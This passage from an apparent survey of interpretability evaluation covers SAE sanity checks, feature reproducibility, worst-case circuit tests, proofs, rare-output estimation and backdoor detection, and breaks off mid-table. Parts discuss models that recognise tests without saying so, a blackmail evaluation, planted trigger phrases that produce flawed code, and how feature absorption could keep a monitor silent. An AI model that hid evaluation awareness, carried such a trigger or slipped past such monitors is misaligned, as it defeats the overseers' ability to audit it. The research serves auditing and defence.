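Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to pick out the right activation, not that it describes the activation truthfully. They imagine a description claiming that words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately" activate the state, and that the state represents a decision to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the first claim, in which case deleting the second, or replacing it with a false account of the state's purpose, would barely change the score.

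They contrast this with an earlier circuit-tracing experiment. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin", and the graph included a feature for Texas. When researchers replaced this feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the graph had been wrong about the feature's role, the answer would probably not have changed in that way. Reconstruction has no comparable step that would expose a false account of an internal state's role.

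The deletion test does not answer this objection, because it covered only claims about the input text. Šekrst and Geld also point out that one would expect the same results if the reconstructor rewarded closeness to the right activation. True claims about a passage tend to be closest, followed by related false claims and then unrelated ones. They interpret the steering results similarly. Changing "reward" to "penalty" altered the model's choice, so the state affects the choice, but the state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards even numbers.

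Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main case studies by means other than reconstruction, which they do not treat as proof. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began. This led the researchers to look for and find training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. In another case, the model reported the correct answer to a sum, 491, after a rigged tool had returned 492. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance, and an attribution graph supported this.

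These checks could have failed, so passing them is evidence that the descriptions were right about the model, as well as that they can identify activations. Šekrst and Geld accept that such checks work for ordinary behaviour, but they worry about hidden goals and deception, where a tester may have nothing to check a description against.

The hardest case in the paper is detecting when a model represents that it is being tested but doesn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response if the description of any sampled token referred to a test. This happened in 4% of a sample of ordinary coding sessions but in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested. Steering the model towards or away from a representation of being tested moved the rate in the expected direction on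 all six evaluations they tried. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations where they tried it.

Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting could produce the same pattern. A better test would separate these possibilities, for instance by comparing realistic prompts that the model has been told are tests with artificial-looking prompts from real users. Without such a test, the evidence suggests that the model has a state that distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but doesn't show that the model believes it is being tested.

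Sampling can also miss signs that the model is aware of being tested. In one evaluation, which gave the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the descriptions revealed this awareness less often than the model's own words did. The 50 sampled tokens were a small part of responses thousands of tokens long, and even descriptions of tokens next to an explicit mention of the test did not refer to it.

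Šekrst and Geld propose that developers report claims about what a state does separately from details that only identify it, and test a sample of those claims by intervention. Developers would also publish the rate of false claims about the input and treat it as the minimum error rate for claims that no one can check. A tester can start by editing a claim to see whether the reconstruction changes. If it stays the same, the score doesn't support the claim. If it changes, the tester can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts. Success would be good evidence for the claim, but failure would not show that the claim is false when steering works only about half the time, as it did with the rabbit.

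## Tests with known features and random baselines

Nobody knows which features a real language model uses, so researchers can't check directly whether an SAE with a high score has found the right ones. They can instead generate artificial activations from features they chose themselves, train an SAE on those activations, and see whether it finds the features. Some researchers test circuits on networks with built-in mechanisms for the same reason. Researchers can also score a deliberately meaningless dictionary for comparison, because a score of 0.90 is much less impressive if a random dictionary gets 0.85.

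### Artificial activations

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues used both methods in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They first drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features. Each artificial activation was a weighted sum of about 20 of these directions. The researchers trained four SAE designs on this data and set each one to the correct dictionary size and number of active features, which nobody knows for a real model.

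In the first version, every feature was equally likely to be active. One design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, had a direction with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features. The researchers attribute the difference to TopK allowing exactly 20 active features on every input, while the other designs let the number vary.

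In the second, more realistic version, the most common features were active on about 6% of activations and the rarest on about one in 300,000. As mentioned earlier, three designs explained about 71% of the variance in this version but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. TopK explained about as much and recovered 43%. All four mainly found the most common features, and the most common 8% account for about 55% of all feature activity in this data. They would probably miss a feature for a rare trigger phrase.

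Unlike the features in this test, real features are not independent of one another. The researchers argue that more realistic data would only make the task harder. That isn't necessarily true, but they also tried SynthSAEBench, a set of artificial activations in which features are correlated and some can be active only when a more general feature is. With 20 active features, the three weaker designs explained 77% to 84% of the variance, but the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its closest match was only 0.31 to 0.44. TopK again did best, with an average similarity of 0.64.

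### Partly random dictionaries

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B and compared them with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** The feature directions are random and never change. The SAE learns only when to use each one.
- **Frozen encoder:** Random weights determine which activations each feature responds to. The SAE learns the threshold for responding and the feature's direction.
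- **Soft-frozen decoder:** The directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

Three tests were used besides variance explained, including an interpretability test and sparse probing. In the interpretability test, one language model describes a feature from passages that activate it, and another uses the description to predict which of 100 new passages will activate it. Sparse probing measures how well a single feature can identify a concept, such as a person's profession. Guessing scores 0.5 on both.

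The causal editing test, called RAVEL, replaces some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still name French as the city's language. The score averages how well the edit makes the intended change and how well it leaves everything else alone.

The best restricted version scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary SAE. On sparse probing the scores were 0.69 and 0.72, and on causal editing they were 0.73 and 0.72. These headline figures take the best restricted version for each test separately. No single version did this well on everything, as these results for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B show:

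| Dictionary | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing result is the most damaging because the frozen decoder's directions really are random. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

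The soft-frozen decoder, which did best on causal editing, is less random than it sounds because it still has plenty of room to learn. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also reach a similarity of about 0.6 to almost any other direction, whereas two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the random baseline's directions have essentially no chance of lining up exactly with a given feature, but partial alignment may be enough to score well. When they raised the required similarity to the starting directions from 0.8 to 0.95, the causal editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68, and with fully frozen directions it was about 0.55. Probing scores barely changed.

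The restricted versions do not fully match ordinary SAEs. Across three layers in the two models, ordinary SAEs did significantly better in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Some of the ties in causal editing are uninformative because ordinary SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 in two of the three layers, and an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5.

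The experiment does show that a dictionary can achieve most of a normal score with very little learning. The researchers present this as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general. They recommend training the three restricted versions alongside any new SAE and reporting the difference in scores on each test.

### Dictionaries for random networks

Another approach is to train the SAE normally but randomise the network. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In many cases, especially in the larger models, features from the random networks were about as interpretable as those from the trained ones.

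SAE features from a random network can be easy to describe because the network still gives each word a consistent vector, so an SAE can learn a feature for a single word. When the researchers replaced the word vectors in a trained model with fresh noise at every occurrence, interpretability fell to near chance. They were able to distinguish trained from random networks by measuring the variety of tokens each feature was active on. This variety increased in later layers of the trained models, which suggests more abstract features, but not in the random networks.

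*SAEBench* ran a similar comparison with Pythia-1B and got a more favourable result. SAEs for the trained model generally scored significantly higher than SAEs for the random one. The exception was targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which checks whether ablating the features for one class, such as nurses, harms only the classifier for that class.

The team advises caution because most of its tests are meant for comparing SAEs on the same network. A trained network contains far more information about professions or sentiment than a random one, so an SAE can score higher on the trained network without having divided that information into the right features.

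### Which scores track the true features

Better reconstruction does not reliably improve the other scores. *SAEBench* compares more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. One design, Matryoshka, trains nested groups of features so that the smaller groups have to reconstruct activations on their own. It was slightly worse than other designs at reconstruction but did best on five of the eight measures. Several designs meant to improve reconstruction scored similarly on the other tests.

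Those other tests need checking too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench and checked whether those whose directions matched the true features more closely also scored higher on the tests. Chanin, who also worked on SAEBench, says this audit complements the comparison with partly random dictionaries.

At its usual setting, TPP had a correlation of −0.03 with the quality of the match. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) measures how well ablating a few features stops a classifier from relying on a misleading cue such as gender. It had a correlation of 0.65, but it gave a perfect dictionary, built from the true features, a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. When SCR ablated 50 or more features, better SAEs tended to get worse scores. Chanin recommends against using either test. They are two of the five tests on which Matryoshka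 did best, which weakens the evidence for that design.

Sparse probing tracked the quality of the match better. For features the SAEs could be expected to learn, the correlation ranged from 0.48 to 0.87, depending on the task and the number of features the classifier could use. This doesn't contradict the high scores of random dictionaries, because a test can rank SAEs roughly correctly and still give a high score to a meaningless one. When the classifier could use 16 features, probing also stopped distinguishing good SAEs from mediocre ones. Nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99 at detecting single features, although their average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

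### Different features in each run

If SAEs find the features a model uses, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random starting weights. They matched the features of two SAEs one to one and counted a pair as shared if the two features had similar directions and responded to similar activations, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 on both.

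Two SAEs for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and two larger ones for Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the others. Many unshared features were easy to interpret. For example, one run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the feature matched to it in another run responded to fragments of longer words. Anyone who treated one dictionary as a complete list of the model's features would miss features like this.

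ReLU SAEs, an older type, agreed more than TopK SAEs, and longer training increased agreement. Massive activations explain some of the disagreement among the features that look most important.

The study of training data by Ghosh and colleagues distinguishes finding a feature's partner in another SAE from matching it closely. For 67% of the features in an SAE trained on 5 million tokens, matching by direction and matching by what activates the feature picked the same partner in the SAE trained on 500 million, compared with the 2% of close matches mentioned earlier. Even the 67% may be inflated, because two of the three example pairs in the paper have the same index number in both SAEs, which suggests that the SAEs started from the same random weights.

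However, two different dictionaries can both be adequate. Suppose some activations vary within a plane. One SAE could describe positions in it with "north" and "east", and another with "north-east" and "north-west". The two pairs share no direction, but either can specify any point in the plane.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence for this in 96 SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The paper compared only feature directions, an easier standard than Paulo and Belrose's. Individual unstable features rarely recurred, but as a group they covered much the same part of the activation space in every run. The paper also tested SAEs on artificial data where 20 of 100 true features lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered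 the other 80 almost every time, while features in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs.

They do not claim that every unstable feature arises this way. The explanation is also a better defence of the dictionary as a whole than of its individual features, which researchers usually label and ablate one at a time.

The unstable features had less effect on the network on average. They were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Ablating them raised reconstruction error and next-token loss by less, even when the researchers ablated four times as many to compensate. But both measures are averages, which give rare inputs little weight.

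Reproducibility distinguishes trained networks from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, but descriptions of the features could still score highly.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether paired features have similar effects on a network's output. The test ablates a feature in an image-processing network, separately ablates its partner from another run, and compares the resulting changes in output. A pair passes if the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the network, layer and dictionary size. None passed when the second sparse autoencoder had random directions, or when Li shuffled the partners.

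Random directions are a weak baseline in this test because they are rarely close to a particular learned feature. The result shows that the similar effects of many matched features are not due to chance, but it doesn't show that these are the features the network uses. Separate runs can make the same mistake. For instance, an SAE can keep fewer features active by learning "starts with S, except in the word 'short'" alongside a feature for "short", and that incentive is the same in every run.

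## Measuring the worst and rarest inputs

In the trigger example, even an error of 10 nats on each of the 10 affected requests would raise the average loss over all 100,000 by only 0.001 nats. If zero ablation adds 11 nats, the fraction of loss recovered would fall from 100% to 99.991%.

Reporting the largest error instead of the average would expose the problem, but only if the test sample includes one of the 10 requests.

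### What a sample can rule out

If a behaviour occurs on a share p of inputs, the chance that n independently drawn inputs include no case of it is (1 − p)^n. The trigger phrase appears in one request in 10,000, so a sample of 5,000 requests has a 61% chance of missing it.

Testers usually face the reverse problem. They have seen no failures and want to know how common failures could still be. Setting (1 − p)^n to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n, so after n inputs without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n:

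| Inputs tested | Chance of missing the trigger | Bound on the failure rate if none fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 0.3% |
| 5,000 | 61% | 0.06% |
| 30,000 | 5% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 0.003% |

Showing in this way that a failure rate is below one in a billion would take 3 billion inputs.

A low failure rate can still mean frequent failures. At the rate in the example, a model that gets a million requests a day would write flawed code about 100 times a day. The bound also assumes that users' requests resemble the sample, but someone who knows the trigger phrase can use it in every request.

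### The worst of a million pairs

Researchers usually report a circuit's average faithfulness. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) took an early alternative approach and looked for the inputs on which three published circuits differed most from their networks. The circuits were for indirect object identification, Greater-Than and completing Python documentation.

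They used resample ablation, with 1,000 normal prompts and 1,000 corrupted ones, and tested all million combinations. In a second version, they matched each corrupted prompt to the normal one more closely, as the original researchers had done. For the indirect-object task, this meant keeping the same place and object and changing only the names. The table gives the KL divergence from the network to the circuit:

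| Circuit | Mean, any pair | Maximum, any pair | Mean, matched pairs | Maximum, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

Mixing the prompts freely is a harsh test. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend it by arguing that the published account of the indirect-object circuit does not involve the place or the object, so changing them should not matter. Even with matched pairs, that circuit's worst result was 15 times its average.

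The Greater-Than circuit did much better. In its ten worst mixed pairs, its top answer always matched the network's. Most of these pairs combined a normal prompt that allowed few answers, such as years after 1694, with a corrupted prompt that allowed almost any.

The indirect-object circuit did especially badly on romantic objects. Six of its ten worst mixed pairs involved a kiss or a necklace, two of the eight objects in the dataset. Given "Then, Erica and Justin went to the house. Justin gave a kiss to", the network predicted "Erica", while the circuit usually predicted "them". The researchers suggest that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts.

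The mixed pairs are weak evidence for this. Four of the six share the sentence about Erica and Justin, and the remaining four of the ten worst pairs involve a basketball. In the corrupted prompts, two people go somewhere and a third gives something away, so "them" is also a natural ending. The replacement signals may therefore have supplied that answer.

The matched pairs are more convincing. The ten worst came from ten different sentences, seven of which involved a kiss or a necklace. Every time, the circuit named the giver instead of the recipient. A researcher could use this pattern, unlike an average score, to look for the missing components.

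### Bounding a percentile

The largest error in a sample depends heavily on luck, so a tester may prefer a high percentile. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso work out how many samples this takes. For example, a tester can get an upper bound on the 99th percentile with 95% confidence as follows:

1. Measure the KL divergence on 1,049 independent samples and sort the results.
2. Allow a safety margin of half a percentage point by taking the value 99.5% of the way up the list. This is the 1,044th value, or the sixth largest.
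3. Conclude that at most 1% of inputs from the same distribution have a larger divergence.

The conclusion is wrong only if five or fewer of the samples came from the worst 1% of the distribution. The expected number is 10.5, and the chance of getting five or fewer is about 5%. This reasoning holds for a distribution of any shape.

The result requires independent samples, but the million pairs reuse the same 2,000 prompts, so the researchers treat them as only 1,000 samples. Higher percentiles also need more data. Bounding the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence and a margin of 0.05 percentage points takes 31,236 samples.

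Even with a 99.9th-percentile error of zero, the description could miss the trigger, which affects only 0.01% of requests. Percentiles also don't measure error on inputs outside the sampled distribution. The researchers point out that the indirect-object circuit might behave quite differently if Mary were secretly planning to give someone an atomic bomb.

### Proofs that cover every input

A mathematical proof can cover inputs that nobody has run. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses such proofs to score descriptions. A good description should let us prove a high lower bound on the network's accuracy with little computation.

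"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 small transformers trained to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. The head attends about 3.4 times as strongly to a number as to the number one below it, then copies whatever it attends to. This copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but that matters only when all four numbers are that small. This happens on roughly one input in 8,000.

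The proof consists of a program that takes the network's weights and calculates a lower bound on its accuracy, plus a mathematical argument that the bound is valid for any weights. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. At one extreme, a program can do nothing and return a bound of 0%. At the other, it can run the network on all 16.8 million inputs and return the exact accuracy. A useful description allows something in between:

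| Method | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group small numbers and assume the worst about each group | 2 million | 70.2% |

These figures are averages over the 151 networks. The 34-million-operation proof works because the head takes a weighted average of what it attends to, so a network that is right on certain simple inputs must also be right on inputs that mix them. The 2-million-operation proof also relies on the finding that attention depends mainly on a number's size.

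The proof has to assume the worst about whatever the description leaves out. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that sets every unexplained part of the network to its most damaging value. The 70.2% is therefore the accuracy that the description can guarantee with that amount of computation. It does not mean that the network fails on the other 29.8% of inputs, or that the description explains 70.2% of the behaviour.

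A better understanding of the network can improve the guarantee without making the proof much longer. Suppose the network's margin for the right answer is the sum of two terms, which are 5 and 0 when some variable y is 0, and 0 and 5 when y is 1. The margin is always 5, but a proof that takes the worst case of each term separately can guarantee only 0. If we know that the second term depends mostly on y, we can add its average for each value of y to the first term before taking the worst case, which recovers the full 5. Without this step, the guarantee in the last row of the table falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

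When a description misses some of a network's behaviour, a proof based on it gives a weaker but still valid guarantee. A description that omits a trigger can reach 99.99% surrogate agreement, but it cannot produce a valid proof that the trigger is absent, because that claim is false. However, a guarantee of 95.3% accuracy could still hold if the network fails on 0.01% of inputs. A proof also needs an exact definition of the property, which is easy for "outputs the largest number" but hard for "writes secure code".

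### Why small errors compound

A proof has to cover the case where unexplained errors combine in the most harmful way. Suppose a description leaves out 100 small effects, each of which changes the network's margin by 0.01 in one direction or the other. The total is typically about 0.1 if the directions are random, but it is 1 in the worst case. If the network's margin is 0.5, random effects will almost certainly not change its answer, but the proof fails because the worst-case total is larger than the margin.

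Gross and colleagues had this problem even with one layer. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, and a simple approximation of the final product was very accurate. Approximating each matrix separately would have shortened the proof, but the worst-case error was then orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

More layers make the problem worse. *BlockCert* (2025) bounds the output error of a simplified transformer by

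output error ≤ sum over blocks of (the block's error × the Lipschitz constants of all later blocks)

For 32 blocks that each have an error of 0.01, the bound is 0.32 if every Lipschitz constant is 1 and about 8,600 if every constant is 1.5. *BlockCert* estimates the errors from recorded inputs and assumes the Lipschitz property for real transformers, so it does not claim a guarantee for every input.

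Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors in a network don't accumulate. If so, even someone who understood everything important about a network might be unable to prove much about it.

### How far proofs have scaled

Later proofs cover harder tasks but still very small networks. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 networks to find the single shuffle of five objects that has the same effect as two given shuffles in sequence. Their description guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks. The proofs took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running the network on every input.

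The guarantee was 0% for about half of the 100 networks. When the researchers inspected these, they found that many worked differently from the description. This difference showed up in the failed proofs but not in the patterns that earlier researchers had used to explain the networks, because all 100 networks showed those patterns.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues also turned an earlier explanation of the same kind of network into a proof, but the proof guaranteed nothing for any of the 100 networks. Previous ablation-style experiments had not refuted that explanation. Those experiments were weak evidence for it, though, because the researchers got similar results on a network for which the explanation could not be true.

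A tight guarantee is strong evidence for a description, but a loose one is only weak evidence against it, because the description may be partly right or the proof may use unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extends the approach to an MLP that adds numbers on a circular scale, like hours on a clock. Earlier work on such networks had left the MLP's calculation unexplained. In each of these projects, researchers wrote the proof by hand for a particular network and task, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies as the main obstacle to scaling. It outlines, so far only in principle, how to build a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary shared between layers. The error bound then depends partly on how much features interfere with one another when they use the same neuron.

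Other recent work proves narrower claims about larger models or small regions of input:

- *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a solver, a program that either confirms a claim or finds a counterexample. In a model the size of GPT-2, it verified a circuit of three connections that closes quotation marks, for all 1,280 prompts in a stated set. The researchers had first removed the model's normalisation and replaced some attention heads with short programs, so the result applies to the altered model.
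- *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) requires a circuit to stay within a set distance of the network throughout a continuous region around an input, not just at sampled points.
- *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a similar standard to attention heads. Some heads that look the same on a single input behave quite differently across the region around it.

These are worst-case tests, and they can catch errors that any finite sample would miss. But adding a trigger phrase to a request is usually a large change, so a proof about small changes to ordinary requests would not cover it.

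### Estimating events too rare to sample

Gross and colleagues suggest that one way to avoid compounding errors is to estimate what typically happens instead of proving what must happen. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, has turned this into a test. If a description captures how a network's activations vary, it should predict the rate of very rare outputs better than running the network the same number of times.

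Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often a particular token would be a model's top prediction on random inputs. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of input, such as strings of Python tokens. The true rates were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured these rates with 4.3 billion inputs but allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model.

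Importance sampling and activation extrapolation are two ways to estimate how often a model produces a rare token. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token, draws many similar inputs, and corrects for having made them more common. If the search makes an input 100,000 times more likely than usual, each time it is drawn counts as 1/100,000 of an occurrence. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the model's activations or outputs on ordinary inputs and calculates how often that distribution would produce the token.

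The better of their two extrapolation methods splits each final-layer activation into two parts. Suppose the token appears only when both parts are unusual, and each is unusual enough on one input in 10,000. Among 65,536 activations, an average of about 6.6 will have the right first part and 6.6 the right second part, but probably none will have both. Combining every first part with every second part gives 4.3 billion artificial activations, of which about 43 produce the token. This gives an estimated rate of one in 100 million, which is correct if the two parts vary independently.

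Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by this extrapolation method, and both did better than ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton were still interested in extrapolation because searching for an input that produces a given output can fail completely. For example, nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output of SHA-256, a cryptographic function, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate because the function's outputs behave as if they were random.

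A model that behaves well whenever it detects a test could create a similar problem. To address this, a tester could define a broad distribution that gives some probability to every input the model might see in use, then estimate the chance of a catastrophic output without having to find an input that causes one.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) retested these methods on the same models. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no examples and returned an estimate of zero. The extrapolation method's estimates were usually too high, especially for the rarest tokens, because the two parts of the activation are not independent. The original comparison had adjusted every method's estimates using the true rates, which a tester would not have in practice.

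One method reaches a rare output token in stages. It fits a distribution to the final-layer activations, keeps those closest to producing the token, generates more like them, and repeats. If each stage keeps a tenth of the activations, nine stages reach an event with a probability of one in a billion.

When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with the older extrapolation method on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the older method did best because it tended to overestimate. A tester worried about catastrophic outputs might reasonably prefer the older method, despite its lower accuracy.

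Both methods describe only the final layer's activations, so they do not test an account of how the network computes those activations. They also learn from ordinary inputs, so if a trigger phrase activates an otherwise inactive mechanism, the fitted distribution may contain no sign of it.

Some methods estimate rare behaviour in ordinary language models without using a simplified description. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) scores each query in a test set by how likely it is to produce a harmful response. It fits a line to the ten highest scores and extrapolates to the highest score expected among, say, a million queries. The result is sensitive to which queries are in the test set, and the method assumes that the pattern among them continues. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) steers a model towards unsafe responses and then corrects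 for the steering, which takes far fewer samples than waiting for unsafe responses to occur naturally.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that a description can beat sampling. Its method starts with a formula for the distribution of inputs and works through the network layer by layer, without running it on any inputs. At each layer, it uses the weights to approximate statistics of the activations, such as their averages and how they vary together, until it reaches the output.

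The new method was tested on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, using about as much computation as running 5,695 inputs. With that many samples, ordinary sampling becomes worse than guessing zero once an event's probability falls below one in 5,695. The new method had a relative error of less than 30% for events 100 times rarer than that, or about one in 570,000. It did better than the alternatives until events were nearly 10,000 times rarer.

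However, these networks were untrained and had random weights. Training creates structure that the method does not account for, and the researchers do not yet know how to include it. They expect that handling trained networks, or networks with adversarially chosen weights, will probably require a record of how the weights were produced. An auditor looking for a planted trigger may not have such a record.

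## Missing features and planted behaviours

An SAE can reveal a trigger phrase only if one of its features responds to the phrase, and training gives it little reason to learn such a feature, because rare features barely affect the average error. Suppose the dictionary has room for one more:

| Candidate feature | Active on | Variance it explains there | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, in a dictionary that already has "mathematics" | 1 token in 100 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
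| The trigger phrase | 1 token in a million | 20% | 0.00002% |

The algebra feature reduces the average error 50 times as much as a feature for the trigger phrase, even though the mathematics feature already captures most of the same information as the algebra feature. If the SAE's training text never contains the trigger phrase, a feature for the phrase doesn't reduce the average error at all.

### A rare concept without a feature

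Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared SAE features with human labels. They trained SAEs on the outputs of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, for bird photographs labelled with 312 attributes. For each attribute, they searched for up to three features that were active on the photographs with that label and inactive on the rest.

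For "brown upperparts", the four photographs that most activated the matching features all had the label. For "purple underparts", which very few birds in the collection have, none of the four showed the attribute. Klotz and colleagues conclude that the SAE was trained on too few examples to learn a feature for it. This is only one attribute, though, and with 256 features the SAE could not have had a separate one for every attribute.

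They also trained a linear probe for each attribute, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to recognise the attribute in a model's activations. The probes did much better than the best-matching features of any SAE design. Some of that gap is unsurprising, because only the probes learned from the labels. But the gap also shows that the image models' outputs contained information about the attributes that no small group of features captured.

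Larger dictionaries did not reliably help. In a test on everyday photographs, the researchers edited one object out of each and checked whether the features matched to that object switched off. With CLIP, two of the SAE designs got worse at this beyond about 1,000 features, while their reconstructions kept improving. The decline was much milder with DINOv2.

### Features with gaps

Even when a dictionary has a feature for a concept, the feature may not respond to every instance. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) showed in *A is for Absorption* that training the dictionary to keep few features active can cause this problem, which they call feature absorption.

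They demonstrated it on artificial activations built from four perpendicular directions. When the directions appeared independently, an SAE with four features recovered them perfectly. The researchers then changed the data so that direction B appeared only together with direction A, just as the word "short" always comes with the property of starting with S. A was present in 25% of inputs and B in 5%:

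| Dictionary | Active when only A is present (20% of inputs) | Active when A and B are present (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Feature for A | Feature for A and feature for B |
| Learned by the SAE | Feature for A | One feature for A and B combined |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly. For these two directions, the correct one averages 0.30 active features per input and the learned one averages 0.25, so training favours the learned one. The learned dictionary's feature for A is inactive on a fifth of the inputs that contain A.

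The same thing happened in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B. One feature seemed to detect words that start with S, but it did not respond to "short", although the model could spell the word. A separate feature for "short" had absorbed the information. This feature pointed about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as the main feature did, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". When the researchers first removed its "starts with S" component, ablating the rest had no significant effect.

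Reconstruction scores cannot detect absorption, because the reconstruction still contains the information. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and changing the number of features or how many could be active did not eliminate it.

In an affected model, a trigger phrase always comes with flawed code by design, so it meets the condition for absorption. If an SAE has learned a feature for each, the phrase's feature could absorb the "flawed code" direction, leaving the general "flawed code" feature inactive when the phrase appears. Someone monitoring the general feature would then get no warning. This could happen only if the phrase were common enough in the SAE's training data to get its own feature. Otherwise, the general feature might still respond.

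### Finding a trigger that researchers already know

Researchers can test whether dictionaries miss such behaviour by planting it. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained or edited into a model so that it appears only when the input contains a trigger.

Backdoors can have almost no effect on ordinary inputs. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, compared a clean and a poisoned copy of Gemma-2-9B on a news classification task by measuring how much each copy's logits favoured the attacker's chosen label over the correct one. When the trigger was a phrase, adding it to the clean model's input raised this margin by 0.5. Poisoning the weights without adding the phrase raised it by less than 0.05. Doing both raised it by 18.7. A tester who scored a description of the poisoned model on ordinary inputs would therefore see almost none of the change.

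The change was still visible in a released SAE from Google's Gemma Scope collection, although that SAE was not trained to find backdoors. One of its features had an average activation of 14.1 when a poisoned model read a trigger, and 0.4 to 0.5 in every other condition. So a dictionary does not always need a new feature for a planted behaviour, because the behaviour may use features the dictionary already has.

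Zeng and colleagues then reset the suspicious features to reference values while the model was running, and compared the result with four existing defences. They tested two ways of planting a backdoor. In one, the attacker adds the trigger to training examples and changes their labels to the target label. In the other, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already have the target label, which makes the tampering harder to notice. The table shows how often the attack still worked:

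| Defence | Changed labels | Original labels |
|---|---|---|
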